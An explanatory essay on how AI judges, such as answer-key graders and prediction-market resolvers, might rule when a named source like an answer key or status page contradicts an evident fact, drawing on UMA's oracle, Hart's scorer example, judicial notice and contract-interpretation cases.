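# How AI judges should rule when the named source contradicts the evident fact

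## What does it mean for a named source to contradict the evident fact?

An AI judge is an AI system whose verdict decides a grade, a dispute or a payout. The people who set one up usually name a source for it to rule by, such as an answer key, a government web page, a price index or a published map. The judge then doesn't have to establish the facts itself, and everyone affected can know beforehand how it will decide. A problem arises when the source is plainly wrong and the judge can see it.

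Suppose a teacher gives a language model geography quizzes and an answer key, and tells it to mark an answer correct if it matches the key. One question asks for the capital of Australia. The key lists Sydney, but a student has written Canberra, which is right.

The model can mark the student wrong, which follows the letter of the instruction, or what its words require as written. It can mark the student right because the teacher presumably wanted to reward people who know the capital, which follows the intent, or what the teacher was trying to achieve. This second ruling is an override, meaning that it departs from the named source because the judge finds the source wrong. Or the model can leave the question unmarked and pass it to the teacher, which is escalation.

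Each choice has a drawback. Following the key penalizes students who answered correctly. Overriding it takes a mark away from everyone who wrote Sydney, and a grader allowed to override the key here is also allowed to do so on questions where the key is right and the grader is wrong. Escalating takes up the teacher's time, which the model was meant to save.

### Three jobs for an AI judge

The quiz is an example of grading against a reference answer, which is the answer given to a grader as correct (also called the answer key or gold answer). The prompt contains the question, the reference answer, the answer under review and an instruction on how to compare them. The grader returns "correct" or "incorrect", or a number of points. The answer under review often comes from another language model, because developers test models by asking them thousands of questions and having a second model grade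 the answers.

An AI judge can also decide a dispute under a contract. The prompt contains the contract, each side's account of what happened, and the document or figure that the contract names. The judge returns a ruling on who owes how much, normally with reasons. Suppose a dairy has agreed to sell milk at whatever price a trade journal prints on the first of the month. The journal prints €4.10 a litre, every other publication prints €0.41, and the buyer refuses to pay.

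The judge's remaining job is to settle a market. Its prompt contains the market's written rules, it can usually search the web, and its verdict determines which side collects the money.

### How a prediction market pays

A prediction market is a place to trade contracts on whether something will happen. On Polymarket, a large blockchain-based market, one dollar creates a pair of shares, one Yes and one No. When the market resolves, each winning share redeems for $1 and each losing share is worth nothing. Someone who bought Yes at 40 cents gains 60 cents or loses 40. Traders read the price as a probability, so they take a Yes share at 65 cents to mean a chance of about 65%. Some markets can also end in a split payout, where each share redeems for part of the dollar.

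The payout follows the ruling, so a trader who is right about the world but wrong about the ruling loses the stake. This is why the resolution criteria, the written rules for how a question will be settled and by which source, matter so much. On Polymarket they cover the source, the end date and the treatment of edge cases, and the company warns traders that the rules, not the market's title, define how it resolves. For example, a market titled "Will the Eastport bridge reopen by Friday?" might have rules that pay Yes if the transport department's status page lists the bridge as open by midnight on Friday. The market would then resolve according to the page, even if the page were wrong about the bridge.

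The program that holds the traders' money cannot look at the bridge or the page. It needs an oracle, the mechanism that tells a blockchain-based market what happened in the world so that it can pay out. For markets on short-run price movements Polymarket uses an automatic price feed. For its other prediction markets it uses an oracle built by a project called UMA, which works on the principle that a proposed answer stands unless somebody objects. The steps are these:

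1. A proposer submits an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. A proposer who turns out to be wrong, or too early, forfeits it.
2. A two-hour challenge window opens. Anyone may dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal stands and the market pays.
3. A first dispute leads to a fresh proposal and a fresh window.
4. A second dispute sends the question to a vote of people who hold UMA's token, after a debate of 24 to 48 hours in which anyone can submit evidence.

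Polymarket's general description allows anyone to make a proposal, but since September 2025 Polymarket has been able to restrict proposals on a given market to approved addresses, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). Anyone can still dispute a proposal. Most markets are now restricted this way, according to *Whitelist*, a page in the community handbook Polymarket Guide. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires proposers to have made at least five proposals in the past six months, with an accuracy above 95%. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026), which audited contracts written for Polymarket's newer system, noted that when a market goes to a second round, the proposal disputed first still goes to its own token vote, but the market disregards the result and follows the latest round.

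UMA's *FAQs* describe the vote. Voters lock up tokens as a stake, and their votes count in proportion to it. They submit sealed votes for 24 hours, so that nobody can copy anyone else, and reveal them over the next 24. An answer wins if at least 65% of all staked tokens back it and at least 5 million tokens took part. Otherwise, the question rolls over to another round. Voters who miss the vote or vote wrongly lose about 0.1% of their stake, and the accurate voters share those tokens. A disputed market takes four to six days in all.

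"Wrongly" here means differently from the winning side. UMA acknowledges that "there's no single source of truth", only a consensus. Its design assumes that strangers who cannot confer will converge on the truth because it is the most obvious answer to agree on. That is a reasonable assumption when the rules and the facts point to the same answer. In the Eastport market, cars are crossing the bridge but the page still reads "closed", so voters have two obvious answers, and nothing in the voting system favours either one.

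AI systems have entered this process at several points. In March 2025 UMA started the Optimistic Truth Bot. According to UMA (2025), it reads Polymarket questions, searches the web or pulls figures from price and sports feeds, and returns "Yes", "No", "50-50" or "Too Early". It published its recommendations alongside those of the human proposers but staked no money on them. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tried models in place of the voters. They gave five models the rules of disputed markets and a web search, told them to use only information from before the vote, and asked for a resolution.

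In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* (2026), an essay for the venture-capital firm a16z crypto, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposed fixing the exact model and prompt on the blockchain when a contract is created, so that traders can inspect both before they bet. The model's output would then decide who gets paid. Any instructions in the prompt for handling a faulty source would therefore be settled before anyone knows that the source will be faulty.

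### Five ways a source can fail

A named source and the world can part company in at least five ways.

- The source is late. Cars cross the Eastport bridge on Thursday, and the status page reads "closed" until Monday.
- The source is mistaken. The answer key lists Sydney.
- Someone has tampered with the source. A contest pays out by an online league table, and a man who has bet on the second-placed team logs in and swaps the top two rows.
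- The source is silent. A lease ties the rent to a city's monthly price index, and the city stopped publishing the index in March.
- People dispute the source's authority. A bet turns on the official result of a yacht club's election, and two rival committees, each claiming to be the club's board, announce different winners.

Several of these have counterparts in real markets. Hall's essay for a16z crypto mentions a government page that took a day to show that a US shutdown had ended, a war map that someone allegedly edited, and a Venezuelan election whose official result the opposition rejected.

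The judge's useful options depend on the kind of case. If the source is late, the judge can wait, unless the rules set a deadline, but waiting doesn't help with a misprint that nobody will correct. If someone has tampered with the source, that person profits when the judge follows it. A silent source strictly contradicts nothing, but it leaves a gap that the judge may be tempted to fill. *UMIP 107*, the proposal that introduced UMA's format for yes-or-no questions, provides for such gaps by letting voters answer that the outcome cannot be determined. In a dispute over authority, the parties may agree on every observable event and still disagree about whose announcement counts.

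These kinds of contradiction are harder for a judge to tell apart than the list suggests, because a misprint, an outdated figure and a malicious edit can all produce the same wrong number. To distinguish them, the judge needs evidence from outside the page, such as an edit history, an earlier copy or a correction notice.

Open disputes are rare in the one setting where anyone has counted them. Wen and colleagues collected 140,582 Polymarket events in October 2025 and found that users had disputed 558, about 0.4%, though trading in disputed markets came to $972 million. Faulty sources account for only some of these disputes. UMA notes that many concern proposals made too early, and disputes fell by 68% in the first month after Polymarket began restricting who could propose outcomes. That compares only two months, so other things may have contributed, but it suggests that careless proposals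 had caused a good share of the disputes.

Better drafting may do little to prevent these disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four models only the rules and timestamps of 1,098 markets, half of them disputed, and asked which ones would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that disputes arise mainly from events outside the text, such as conflicting reports and delays in official confirmation. The result doesn't prove this, since the models may have missed a signal in the wording. But their conclusion fits the bridge example, where whoever wrote the rules could not have known that the page would go stale that particular weekend.

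### When a fact is evident

A source can contradict an evident fact only when the judge can be sure of the fact. An evident fact here means one that informed people could not reasonably dispute after looking at the available evidence. This standard is close to the one American courts use for judicial notice, the practice of accepting a fact without requiring proof.

Under *Rule 201* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may take notice of a fact that is "not subject to reasonable dispute", either because it is generally known in the area where the court sits or because the court can accurately and readily determine it "from sources whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". The drafting committee called "a high degree of indisputability" the essential prerequisite. A party who asks in time is entitled to be heard on whether the court should notice the fact, even after the court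 has done so.

Canberra passes on both grounds because most Australians know it is the capital and any atlas confirms it. The reopened bridge passes if there is dated footage of traffic and the local papers covered the reopening. Many heated disputes fail. For example, traders who argued over whether President Zelensky had worn a suit to a NATO summit could all see the same photographs but disagreed about what counts as a suit.

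A judge's own certainty, however strong, does not pass the test. The Supreme Court of Kentucky applied a state rule that closely follows the federal one in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Bertrand Howlett* (2010), in an opinion by Justice Cunningham. Howlett, on trial for drunk driving, testified that he had burped during the twenty-minute observation period before his breath test. The trial judge, who had once prosecuted such cases, took judicial notice that a burp restarts the clock and immediately found Howlett not guilty. He attributed the requirement to the machine's manufacturer, which he named as "Smith and Wesson", but the manufacturer was CMI. The Supreme Court held that a fact peculiarly known to the judge is neither generally known nor readily determined from an unquestionable source, and that the judge had given the prosecution no chance to respond. According to the commentary in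 the Hawaii Revised Statutes, courts in Hawaii also do not accept a judge's personal knowledge unless the community knows the fact as well.

The Kentucky trial judge may well have been right about burps. One justice dissented on that ground, citing CMI's actual manual and an earlier decision that belching can contaminate the sample. But the only support the trial judge had offered that anyone else could check was a source he had misremembered.

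A language model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training rather than from the prompt, has much the same standing. The people affected cannot inspect it. A model can also attach a false citation to a true fact, as the judge did. And its knowledge can be out of date. A model trained on text up to early 2022 would confidently reject "Astana" as the capital of Kazakhstan, because the city was then called Nur-Sultan. It became Astana again that September, so the model would be rejecting a correct answer. A model's confidence is a good reason to check a fact, but the fact is evident only if the judge finds it in sources that the losing side could also read.

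This restriction applies only to the facts that decide the case, so a judge may still use background knowledge. According to the committee's notes to Rule 201, every case draws on hundreds of facts that nobody proves. When a witness mentions a car, for example, the judge and jury assume it has an engine and four wheels. An AI judge needs the same kind of knowledge to understand its prompt.

The judge also can't rely on the market price alone to establish what happened. The Optimistic Truth Bot had a component that rejected an answer as unsafe when the market price implied at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome. UMA reports that this catches bad data from price and sports feeds, because the odds look wrong. The check is sensible, but traders bet on the ruling, so once they doubt that it will match events, the price reflects that doubt too. In Eastport, No shares could be selling at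 90 cents on Friday evening while traffic is crossing the bridge, if traders expect a No ruling.

Rule 201 covers when a court may treat a fact as established, but not whether that fact may displace a source the judge has been instructed to follow. An AI judge could be certain, by the strictest reading of the rule, that the bridge was open on Thursday and still have to rule for the No side if the traders had agreed to bet on what the page showed.

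## Does the source define the outcome or only give evidence of it?

Traders can bet on what a web page will show about a bridge, or bet on the state of the bridge and use the page as evidence. The two bets may be worded almost identically, but the page can be wrong about the outcome only if the bet is on the bridge.

A defining source's statement is itself the event to be ruled on, so the source cannot be wrong about the outcome. People name an evidential source because it usually reports the fact correctly, but it can be wrong. Metaculus, a forecasting site, makes the same distinction. Some of its questions are about the acts or statements of a particular body, such as how many electoral votes a candidate wins "according to the Electoral College". Others are about the truth, and the source is an acceptable approximation to it, such as how many Americans die of COVID-19 in a year "according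 to the CDC", the national public health agency. A later study could show that the CDC had missed deaths, but no study could show that the Electoral College had miscounted in the same way, because the question is about the votes its own members cast.

A delay in updating the source is an error if the source only gives evidence of the outcome, but not if it defines the outcome. In Eastport, cars crossed the bridge on Thursday, but the status page read "closed" until Monday. If the question is when the department will list the bridge as open, Monday is the right answer. If the question is when the bridge will reopen, according to the department, Monday is four days late.

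A judge can also misidentify the defining source. Suppose the bet is on what the department will announce. A newspaper that garbles the announcement doesn't change it, and neither does a technician who types the wrong word into the status page. The announcement defines the outcome, and the newspaper and the page are only evidence of the announcement.

### A ruling can be final and still be wrong

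Rules often make a source's word final, but that alone doesn't mean the source defines the outcome. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained why in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* (1961), a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, using the example of the official scorer in a game.

Many games have no scorer, and the players apply the scoring rule themselves and usually agree. Suppose they then appoint a scorer and make his rulings final. Only his count now affects the result, but the scoring rule is the same as before, and his duty is to apply it as well as he can. He may make an honest mistake, or be drunk, and record a run when the batsman never moved. That run counts even though the ruling was wrong, because the scorer's rulings are, in Hart's terms, final but not infallible.

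Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so a ruling cannot be mistaken. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) recounts a similar distinction drawn by Ronald Dworkin, a prominent critic of Hart. An official may have discretion because nobody can review the decision, or because no standard set by the relevant authority controls it. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol has a standard to meet even if nobody will check his choice, whereas a sergeant ordered to take any five men does not.

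A defining source is like the scorer in scorer's discretion, while an evidential source is like an ordinary scorer, whose rulings the players may or may not have made final. The judge has to find out whether the source can be wrong and, if it can, whether it is final anyway. The answer key in the geography quiz is plainly evidential, since listing Sydney doesn't make Sydney the capital. But the organizers of a national exam could still declare the printed key final, perhaps to avoid regrading thousands of papers, and the grader would then have to mark Canberra wrong despite knowing it was right. Contracts that make an engineer's certificate final work similarly, within limits set by courts.

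The philosopher John Searle held that some verdicts both describe a state of affairs and bring it about. The legal theorist D.W.P. Ruiter objected that, on this account, a judge who convicted an innocent man would make him guilty, and the verdict would be true. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a paper in argumentation theory, tries to explain how a verdict can be final but false by separating two discussions. In the dispute between the parties, the verdict settles the matter, and the man is guilty for legal purposes. In the discussion between the judge and the parties, the verdict is a claim that the judge has to defend, and a party can attack it on appeal.

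When an AI judge writes its reasons, it can keep the ruling separate from the facts. It can write "The market resolves No", which settles who collects the money, without falsely stating that the Eastport bridge was closed on Friday.

### The realist objection

Legal realists, who emerged in the United States in the early twentieth century, thought the law was ultimately what judges would enforce. One of them, Karl Llewellyn, compared judges to umpires in 1930 as a criticism, since he thought both could be partial, stubborn and ignorant. Aaron Harper's book *Sports Realism* (2022) applies the theory to games. According to *Aaron Harper's Sports Realism* (Walker, 2024), Harper holds that players care most about what the next call will be, so it is more useful to understand how officials apply the rules than to understand the rules as written.

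A bolder version concerns the facts themselves. In 2010 the baseball umpire Jim Joyce called a runner safe at first base, which cost the pitcher Armando Galarraga a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base. Commentators called the ruling a mistake. In *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong*, Griffioen points out that they were assuming the umpire's ruling has no bearing on whether a runner is safe. She treats the case as a version of the Euthyphro dilemma, Plato's puzzle about whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. NHPR's *Nobody's Perfect*, an essay from a New Hampshire radio station, describes rival pictures of the umpire as a measuring instrument that a better one could replace and as a special class of player.

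Traders have a practical reason to be realists, since they make money by predicting the ruling, right or wrong.

Hart's main reply was that the prediction theory cannot describe what the judge is doing. A lawyer advising a client may predict the court's decision, but a court deciding what a rule requires isn't forecasting its own ruling. The predictions also depend on officials treating the rules as standards. We can predict that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally because we know the player accepts the rule. Hart also argued that exceptions don't make a rule empty, since "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." A promise to visit a friend is still binding even though a man may break it when someone else is dangerously ill.

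UMA's voters are a harder case for Hart, because the penalty for voting against the winning side gives them a reason to predict each other's votes. But they can predict those votes mainly because they expect each other to apply the rules.

Walker also argues against the realists that famous appeals and bizarre calls give a misleading picture of law and sport, because most cases are routine. That seems right for prediction markets too, where open disputes are rare. Realism describes a trader's position well, but it doesn't help a judge decide how to rule.

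Hart conceded that a game can change. Players can tolerate an occasional bad ruling and still be playing cricket, but if the scorer regularly ignores the scoring rule and the players go along with it, they are now playing a different game, scorer's discretion. Similarly, if a status page were wrong every month and traders kept betting on what it would show, it would be hard to argue that they were still betting on the bridge rather than on the page.

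### Signs in the wording

A judge can't tell from the phrase "according to" whether a source defines the outcome or only gives evidence of it, since both Metaculus examples contain the phrase. Other features of an instruction are more informative.

- The main verb. "Announces", "publishes", "lists" and "certifies" describe something the source does, which suggests a defining source. "Occurs", "reopens" and "launches" describe events that can happen whether or not anyone reports them, which suggests an evidential one.
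- A fallback source. If the rules name a second source to use when the first is unavailable, they are probably about a fact that both can report. A newspaper can report that a bridge is open, but it cannot make an announcement for the transport department.
- A replacement clause. In a 2022 filing with its US regulator, the prediction exchange Kalshi reserved the power to name a new source if something materially affected the old one's reliability. Reliability matters only if there is something to be reliable about. Metaculus replaces inadequate sources by default, but question writers can prevent this by specifying that a question tracks one source's publications "regardless of publications by other sources". That wording suggests a defining source.
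- A correction clause. If later corrections count, the drafters thought the first report might be wrong. Some Metaculus questions, for example, resolve on early election results and change if the final results differ. A clause that excludes corrections makes the first report final, but doesn't show that the report defines the outcome.
- The title and the fine print. A title that asks about an event is some evidence that the source is evidential, even if the rules mention only the source.

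These signs can conflict within one contract. Kalshi has offered a contract on whether a golfer makes the cut, meaning that he or she survives the elimination partway through a tournament. The outcome depends on the player's "official cut status", as reported on the governing body's leaderboard, and revisions made after the contract expires don't count. These terms could describe a source that defines the outcome. But the contract also lists ESPN, Fox Sports and several other broadcasters as sources ranked below the governing body, and none of them can decide who makes the cut. The most natural reading is that the governing body's decision is the event and that the leaderboard and the broadcasters are evidence of it. Under the contract, directions to particular websites are a convenience and aren't binding, so the web address has less authority than the leaderboard.

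Price contracts come closer to having a source that purely defines the outcome. Kalshi's *CRYPTO* rules name one source and use the average of a named index over the 60 seconds before a stated time. Polymarket's markets on short-run price movements compare two average prices from a single stream supplied by the data company Chainlink, and resolve Up if the final price is at least as high as the starting one. Bitcoin trades at slightly different prices on different exchanges, so there is no single true price to check an index against. But an index provider can still make an arithmetical mistake. The word "average" works like a scoring rule, and a figure that isn't the average of its inputs breaks that rule.

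### Two instructions about a volcano

Suppose an AI judge receives one of these instructions:

- "Give the date on which the observatory announces the end of the eruption."
- "Give the date on which the eruption ends, according to the observatory."

Suppose a volcano's lava stops on 3 May. The observatory's staff wait six days to be sure, then post a bulletin on 9 May giving 3 May as the end of the eruption. Relying on that bulletin, a judge instructed to use the date the observatory announces the end should answer 9 May, while a judge instructed to use the date the eruption ends should answer 3 May.

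Suppose the bulletin contains a typing error and gives the date as 3 March, although dated satellite images show lava flowing throughout April. The error doesn't affect the "announces" instruction, because the bulletin still went out on 9 May. Under the "ends" instruction, the source is wrong about the outcome, and the judge must decide whether to follow it. If the instruction also names the national geological survey as a fallback, that is some reason to think the writer wanted the true date. If it adds "as first published, ignoring corrections", the writer has chosen to let the first published date stand, and the judge has a strong reason to answer 3 March.

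If the observatory never posts a bulletin, the answer under the "announces" instruction is simply that no announcement took place. The "ends" instruction doesn't cover this case, since the eruption has ended but the source hasn't reported it.

### When the title asks about the fact and the rules name only the source

The Eastport market is harder to classify than either volcano instruction. Its title is a question about the bridge, which suggests that the status page is evidence of the outcome, but its rules mention only the page, which suggests that the page defines the outcome. Polymarket's policy that the rules govern settles which text the judge should apply, but not what the people who wrote or accepted that text would have wanted if the page became outdated.

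People may not have meant anything about the situation the judge faces, though a trader who loses on a No ruling may complain that the judge ignored what everyone meant. Hart argued that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled. A council that bans vehicles from a park is thinking of cars and buses. When a child arrives in an electric toy car, the council's intentions don't settle whether it is allowed, because the council never weighed quiet against children's play, and someone now has to choose. The drafter in Eastport presumably wanted a market about the bridge and also a result that nobody could argue with. The page served both aims until it went stale. Hart saw the same difficulty in appointing a scorer, because the players' wish to have the scoring rule followed can conflict with their wish for final decisions.

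Rule-makers sometimes intend a ruling to differ from the fact. In cricket, an umpire cannot give a batsman out unless the fielding side appeals, even if he is in fact out. Lenta and Beck (2006), in *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence*, see a clear purpose in making the fielders ask, much as a plaintiff has to petition a court. They contrast this with a case where the umpire is certain that a batsman is out in one of two ways but cannot tell which, because he isn't sure whether the ball touched the bat. The laws require certainty about one particular way, so he must rule "not out". They find no purpose behind that result and presume that the rule-makers never foresaw it. A market rule that excludes later corrections looks deliberate, like the appeal requirement. The bare mention of a status page could be deliberate or an oversight.

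The traders may also have intended different things. One bought Yes because she expected the repairs to finish on time, while another bought No after reading the rules and noticing that the department was slow to update its page. Both acted sensibly, but a ruling based on a single market intent would have to favour one of them. Metaculus compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract and worries that two careful readers could reach different reasonable interpretations, leaving one with a poor score through no fault of their own. It can annul such a question so that nobody's forecast counts. Polymarket can publish a clarification after trading begins, but the clarification cannot change the question's "fundamental intent", so it helps little when people disagree about that intent.

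The geography quiz is an easier case because it has one author, her purpose is plain, and no student relied on the misprint. Unless she has made the key final, a grader that marks Canberra wrong is ignoring the author's intent, which it could easily identify.

A real market on North Korean missiles, described by Juan Gil of the research group Rethink Priorities in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, had the more difficult structure. The exchange Tradesports offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, and named the US Department of Defense as the source that would confirm the launch and that the missile had left North Korean airspace. North Korea launched the missile, but the department told Tradesports it would not comment on those specifics, citing national intelligence and security, and the contract resolved negatively. Matt Bonner,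 a Tradesports spokesman, argued that the confirmation source is an integral part of what people are trading and that traders have to know the rules. Gil considers this a case where the letter and spirit of a question diverged, but he doesn't think the drafters were obviously wrong to choose the department, since its reports do seem to track launches.

Bonner's argument shows that traders had been warned about the source, but not that they were betting on what the Department of Defense would say. The word "confirm" suggests that they were betting on the launch itself and that the department's statement was proof of it. The department had not denied the launch, either. But requiring one named body to confirm an event is also a natural way to write a bet on whether that body will confirm it. Asking the drafters which they meant might not have helped, because they had probably chosen the department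 assuming it would answer.

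## How does contract law choose between the words and the purpose?

Courts often have to apply a contract to a situation that its drafters never considered. They can't rely on what each side says it meant, since each will give the answer that helps its case. Under the plain-meaning rule, some courts enforce the words as written unless the words are unclear. Others take a contextual approach and consider the circumstances of the deal before deciding what the words mean.

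Both schools say they are looking for what the parties intended, but they disagree about how a judge may find it. They mostly dispute the use of extrinsic evidence, which is anything outside the document, such as letters, earlier dealings or testimony about the negotiations. Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott wrote in *Contract Interpretation Redux* (2010) that interpretation was still the largest single source of contract litigation between firms, partly because of this divide.

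### The plain-meaning rule

In *W.W.W. Associates, Inc. v. Giancontieri* (1990), New York's highest court ruled on a land sale. A developer had agreed in 1986 to buy two acres in Suffolk County for $750,000. The sellers were being sued over the land, so the parties added a paragraph saying that if the lawsuit delayed the sale and was still unresolved on 1 June 1987, "either party shall have the right to cancel". The lawsuit was still unresolved on that date. The developer wanted to buy anyway, but the sellers cancelled on 2 June.

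The developer's vice-president swore that the paragraph was there only to protect the buyer, which had feared that the lawsuit would keep it from getting a construction loan. He also said a broker had told him that the sellers were doing nothing to defend the lawsuit, so that they could cancel and perhaps sell for more. The sellers did not answer these claims and relied on the words "either party".

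An intermediate court ruled for the developer, and the New York Court of Appeals unanimously reversed. It held that a judge must start with the document and may turn to outside evidence only if the document is ambiguous. Outside evidence cannot create the ambiguity. The court reasoned that this rule protects contracts from fraudulent claims, perjury, failing memories, the death of witnesses and juries that misjudge the evidence.

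The court looked for the contract's purpose in the document itself. Nearby paragraphs gave other cancellation rights to the buyer alone, so the parties knew how to write a one-sided right when they wanted one. The sellers also had a plausible reason to want a way out, because they were lending the buyer two-thirds of the price. Similarly, a strict judge in the Eastport case could consider a fallback source or a correction clause, because both would be in the rules.

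English courts look at the background to a contract even when its words seem clear, but they can still enforce clear words when the results are alarming. *Arnold v Britton and Others* (2015) concerned 25 leases of holiday chalets in South Wales. A clause in each lease required the tenant to pay "a proportionate part" of the landlord's expenses for services such as mowing and refuse collection, and then fixed the payment at £90 for the first year, rising by 10% every year. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the charge on a lease granted in 1980 would be over £2,500 in 2015 and over £550,000 by 2072.

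The tenants argued that the fixed sum was only a ceiling on their share of the real costs, as if the clause had included the words "up to". The court rejected this by four votes to one. Lord Neuberger, who wrote the main judgment, thought the clause was clear and that the parties had an understandable reason for it, since a fixed sum avoids arguments about costs. Inflation had exceeded 10% in several years in the 1970s and 1980s, so the formula was a gamble for both sides. Lord Carnwath dissented because he thought the clause was meant to share out the landlord's actual expenses, and that only the clearest words could justify such an improbable result.

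### The contextual approach

The best-known American decision on the other side is *Pacific Gas & E. Co. v. G. W. Thomas Drayage etc. Co.* (1968). A contractor had agreed to replace the metal cover of a power company's steam turbine and to "indemnify" the company against "all loss, damage, expense and liability" resulting from injury to property. The cover fell and damaged the turbine, which cost $25,144.51 to repair.

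The contractor said that the clause covered only damage to other people's property. As evidence, it offered admissions by the company's agents and its own conduct under similar contracts with the company. The trial judge called the wording "the classic language for a third party indemnity provision", but he held that it plainly covered the turbine too and refused to hear the evidence.

The California Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a judge should admit outside evidence relevant to proving a meaning the words are "reasonably susceptible" to, even if they look clear at first. He argued that words don't have fixed meanings, so a judge who excludes the parties' evidence still relies on something outside the document, namely the judge's own experience of language. An AI judge that reads a clause without context similarly relies on what it learned in training.

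Traynor's footnotes cite a court that had accepted that "ton" in a lease meant 2,240 pounds, although a ton by statute was 2,000. Another court had accepted that "United Kingdom" in a film distribution contract included Ireland. Judges who relied on a dictionary might have enforced terms that neither side had agreed to.

The decision is narrower than its reputation. It held only that the trial court should have heard the evidence, not that the contractor was right. It also kept the rule that outside evidence cannot add to or vary the terms of a written contract. The volcano instruction asks when the eruption ends, "according to the observatory". This could reasonably mean either the true date or the observatory's date, so Traynor's test would admit evidence about which one the writer wanted. Under the Eastport rules, Yes pays out if the page "lists the bridge as open". It is hard to read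 those words as meaning that the bridge is open whatever the page lists, so a judge who considers context might also rule No.

### Why firms might prefer the letter

A strict rule sometimes enforces a bargain that nobody wanted. Schwartz and Scott (2003) argued in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* that firms would often choose such a rule anyway, because a full hearing costs more than it is worth to them.

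Suppose a dairy and a cheesemaker disagree about a clause that, read correctly, entitles the dairy to €100,000. A court that reads only the contract is equally likely to award €80,000 or €120,000, and the case costs the two firms €5,000. A court that hears every witness always awards €100,000, but the case costs them €30,000. The average award is the same, so a firm with many contracts can expect the errors to cancel out and gains only a steadier result from the more expensive hearing.

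Schwartz and Scott favoured a default in which the court looks at little beyond the contract, a dictionary and an account of what the parties did. Firms that wanted a fuller inquiry could ask for one in the contract. Schwartz and Scott thought the state should follow firms' preferences as long as the contract doesn't harm anyone else.

The argument depends on errors going both ways and on the parties being able to absorb a loss. A status page that lags behind events errs in only one direction, since it keeps listing a bridge as closed after the bridge opens. Traders who know about the lag can allow for it in their prices, but an unexpected lag transfers money from traders who bet Yes to those who bet No. A student who loses a university place because of a misprinted answer key can't make up the loss over hundreds of other exams. Schwartz and Scott limited their theory to contracts between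 firms, and a judge should hesitate to extend it to students.

*Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996), by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, offers evidence about what merchants choose. She studied the private arbitration system of the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body. Its arbitrators, who came from the trade, applied written terms and trade rules strictly and did not let custom or past dealings override explicit terms.

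Bernstein argued that merchants follow one set of norms while they are getting along and another after they have fallen out. A buyer who expects to do more business with a seller may accept wheat that arrives two days late, but if the relationship breaks down, the buyer wants the arbitrators to apply the written deadline. If arbitrators treated the earlier favours as evidence of what the deadline meant, buyers would have a reason to stop granting them.

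Influential American rules take the opposite approach. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law that courts often consult, judges should read an agreement consistently with the parties' past dealings and with trade usage wherever that is reasonable. According to the comment reproduced in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, this applies even if nobody has found an ambiguity. The buyer who accepted late wheat as a favour could then have that favour used against it.

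Prediction-market traders resemble Bernstein's merchants after a falling-out, because most are strangers with no relationship to preserve. The written rules are the main thing they share. The teacher in the geography quiz, by contrast, will see her students again next week and can correct the mark.

### The contextualist reply

Reading only the text doesn't guarantee a predictable result, because judges can find opposite plain meanings in the same words. Klass (2016), in *On Plain Meaning and Pacific Gas*, points out that this happened in the turbine case before it reached Traynor. The trial court focused on "all loss, damage, expense and liability" and held, without needing witnesses, that the clause covered the turbine. The intermediate appeals court focused on "indemnify", which a California statute defined as saving someone from a legal consequence of another person's conduct. Damage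 to one's own turbine isn't a legal consequence, so that court held, also without needing witnesses, that the clause didn't cover it.

Critics of Traynor's decision worry that it makes every contract uncertain. Klass quotes Judge Alex Kozinski, who complained in 1988 that even a clear contract negotiated by lawyers could no longer prevent expensive litigation if one side had "a strong enough motive" to challenge it. Klass agrees that outside evidence makes a court more likely to find new meanings. The size of that increase is what matters, and he notes that there isn't much data on it.

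Bernstein's evidence is also weaker support for literal AI judges than it first appears. Her arbitrators knew the grain trade, so they already had much of the context when they read a contract. A judge from outside the trade could read the same contract just as strictly and misunderstand it. Her findings support strict reading by people who know what the words mean to the parties, and a language model may not know this for a particular market.

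### How strict courts correct a text

Even courts that favour the literal wording may correct an obvious slip, reject a reading that would make the agreement nonsensical, or rewrite the document to record what both parties had actually agreed.

*Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd & Ors* (2009), a decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, combined the first two. Persimmon, a housebuilder, was developing land that belonged to Chartbrook. It owed Chartbrook a minimum amount for each flat, which came to £53,438 for a typical one, plus an additional payment if the flat sold well. The contract defined the additional payment as 23.4% of the price "in excess of" the minimum, after an allowance for sales costs. Leaving those costs aside, the two companies read the formula as follows:

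- Chartbrook: 23.4% × (price − £53,438)
- Persimmon: (23.4% × price) − £53,438, with nothing due if the result is negative

The parties had expected a typical flat to sell for about £200,000. At that price, Chartbrook's formula gives an additional payment of £34,296 and Persimmon's gives nothing, because 23.4% of the price is less than the minimum. At £250,000, the payments are £45,996 and £5,062. For the whole development, Chartbrook claimed £4,484,862 and Persimmon calculated £897,051.

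Chartbrook's reading followed ordinary grammar, and the trial judge and two of the three Court of Appeal judges accepted it. The House of Lords preferred Persimmon's reading. Lord Hoffmann noted that on Chartbrook's reading the "additional" payment was due whenever a flat sold for more than £53,438, which would happen unless the housing market collapsed. The parties had carefully calculated that sum as the value of the land under one flat, so it made no sense as a guess at the lowest price the entire flat might fetch.

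Hoffmann started from a two-part test that Mr Justice Brightman had set out in 1981. The document must contain a clear mistake on its face, and it must be clear how to correct it. Hoffmann added that the judge may use the background to the contract, as well as its text, to decide whether there is a mistake. If both conditions are met, there is no limit to how much of the wording the court may correct.

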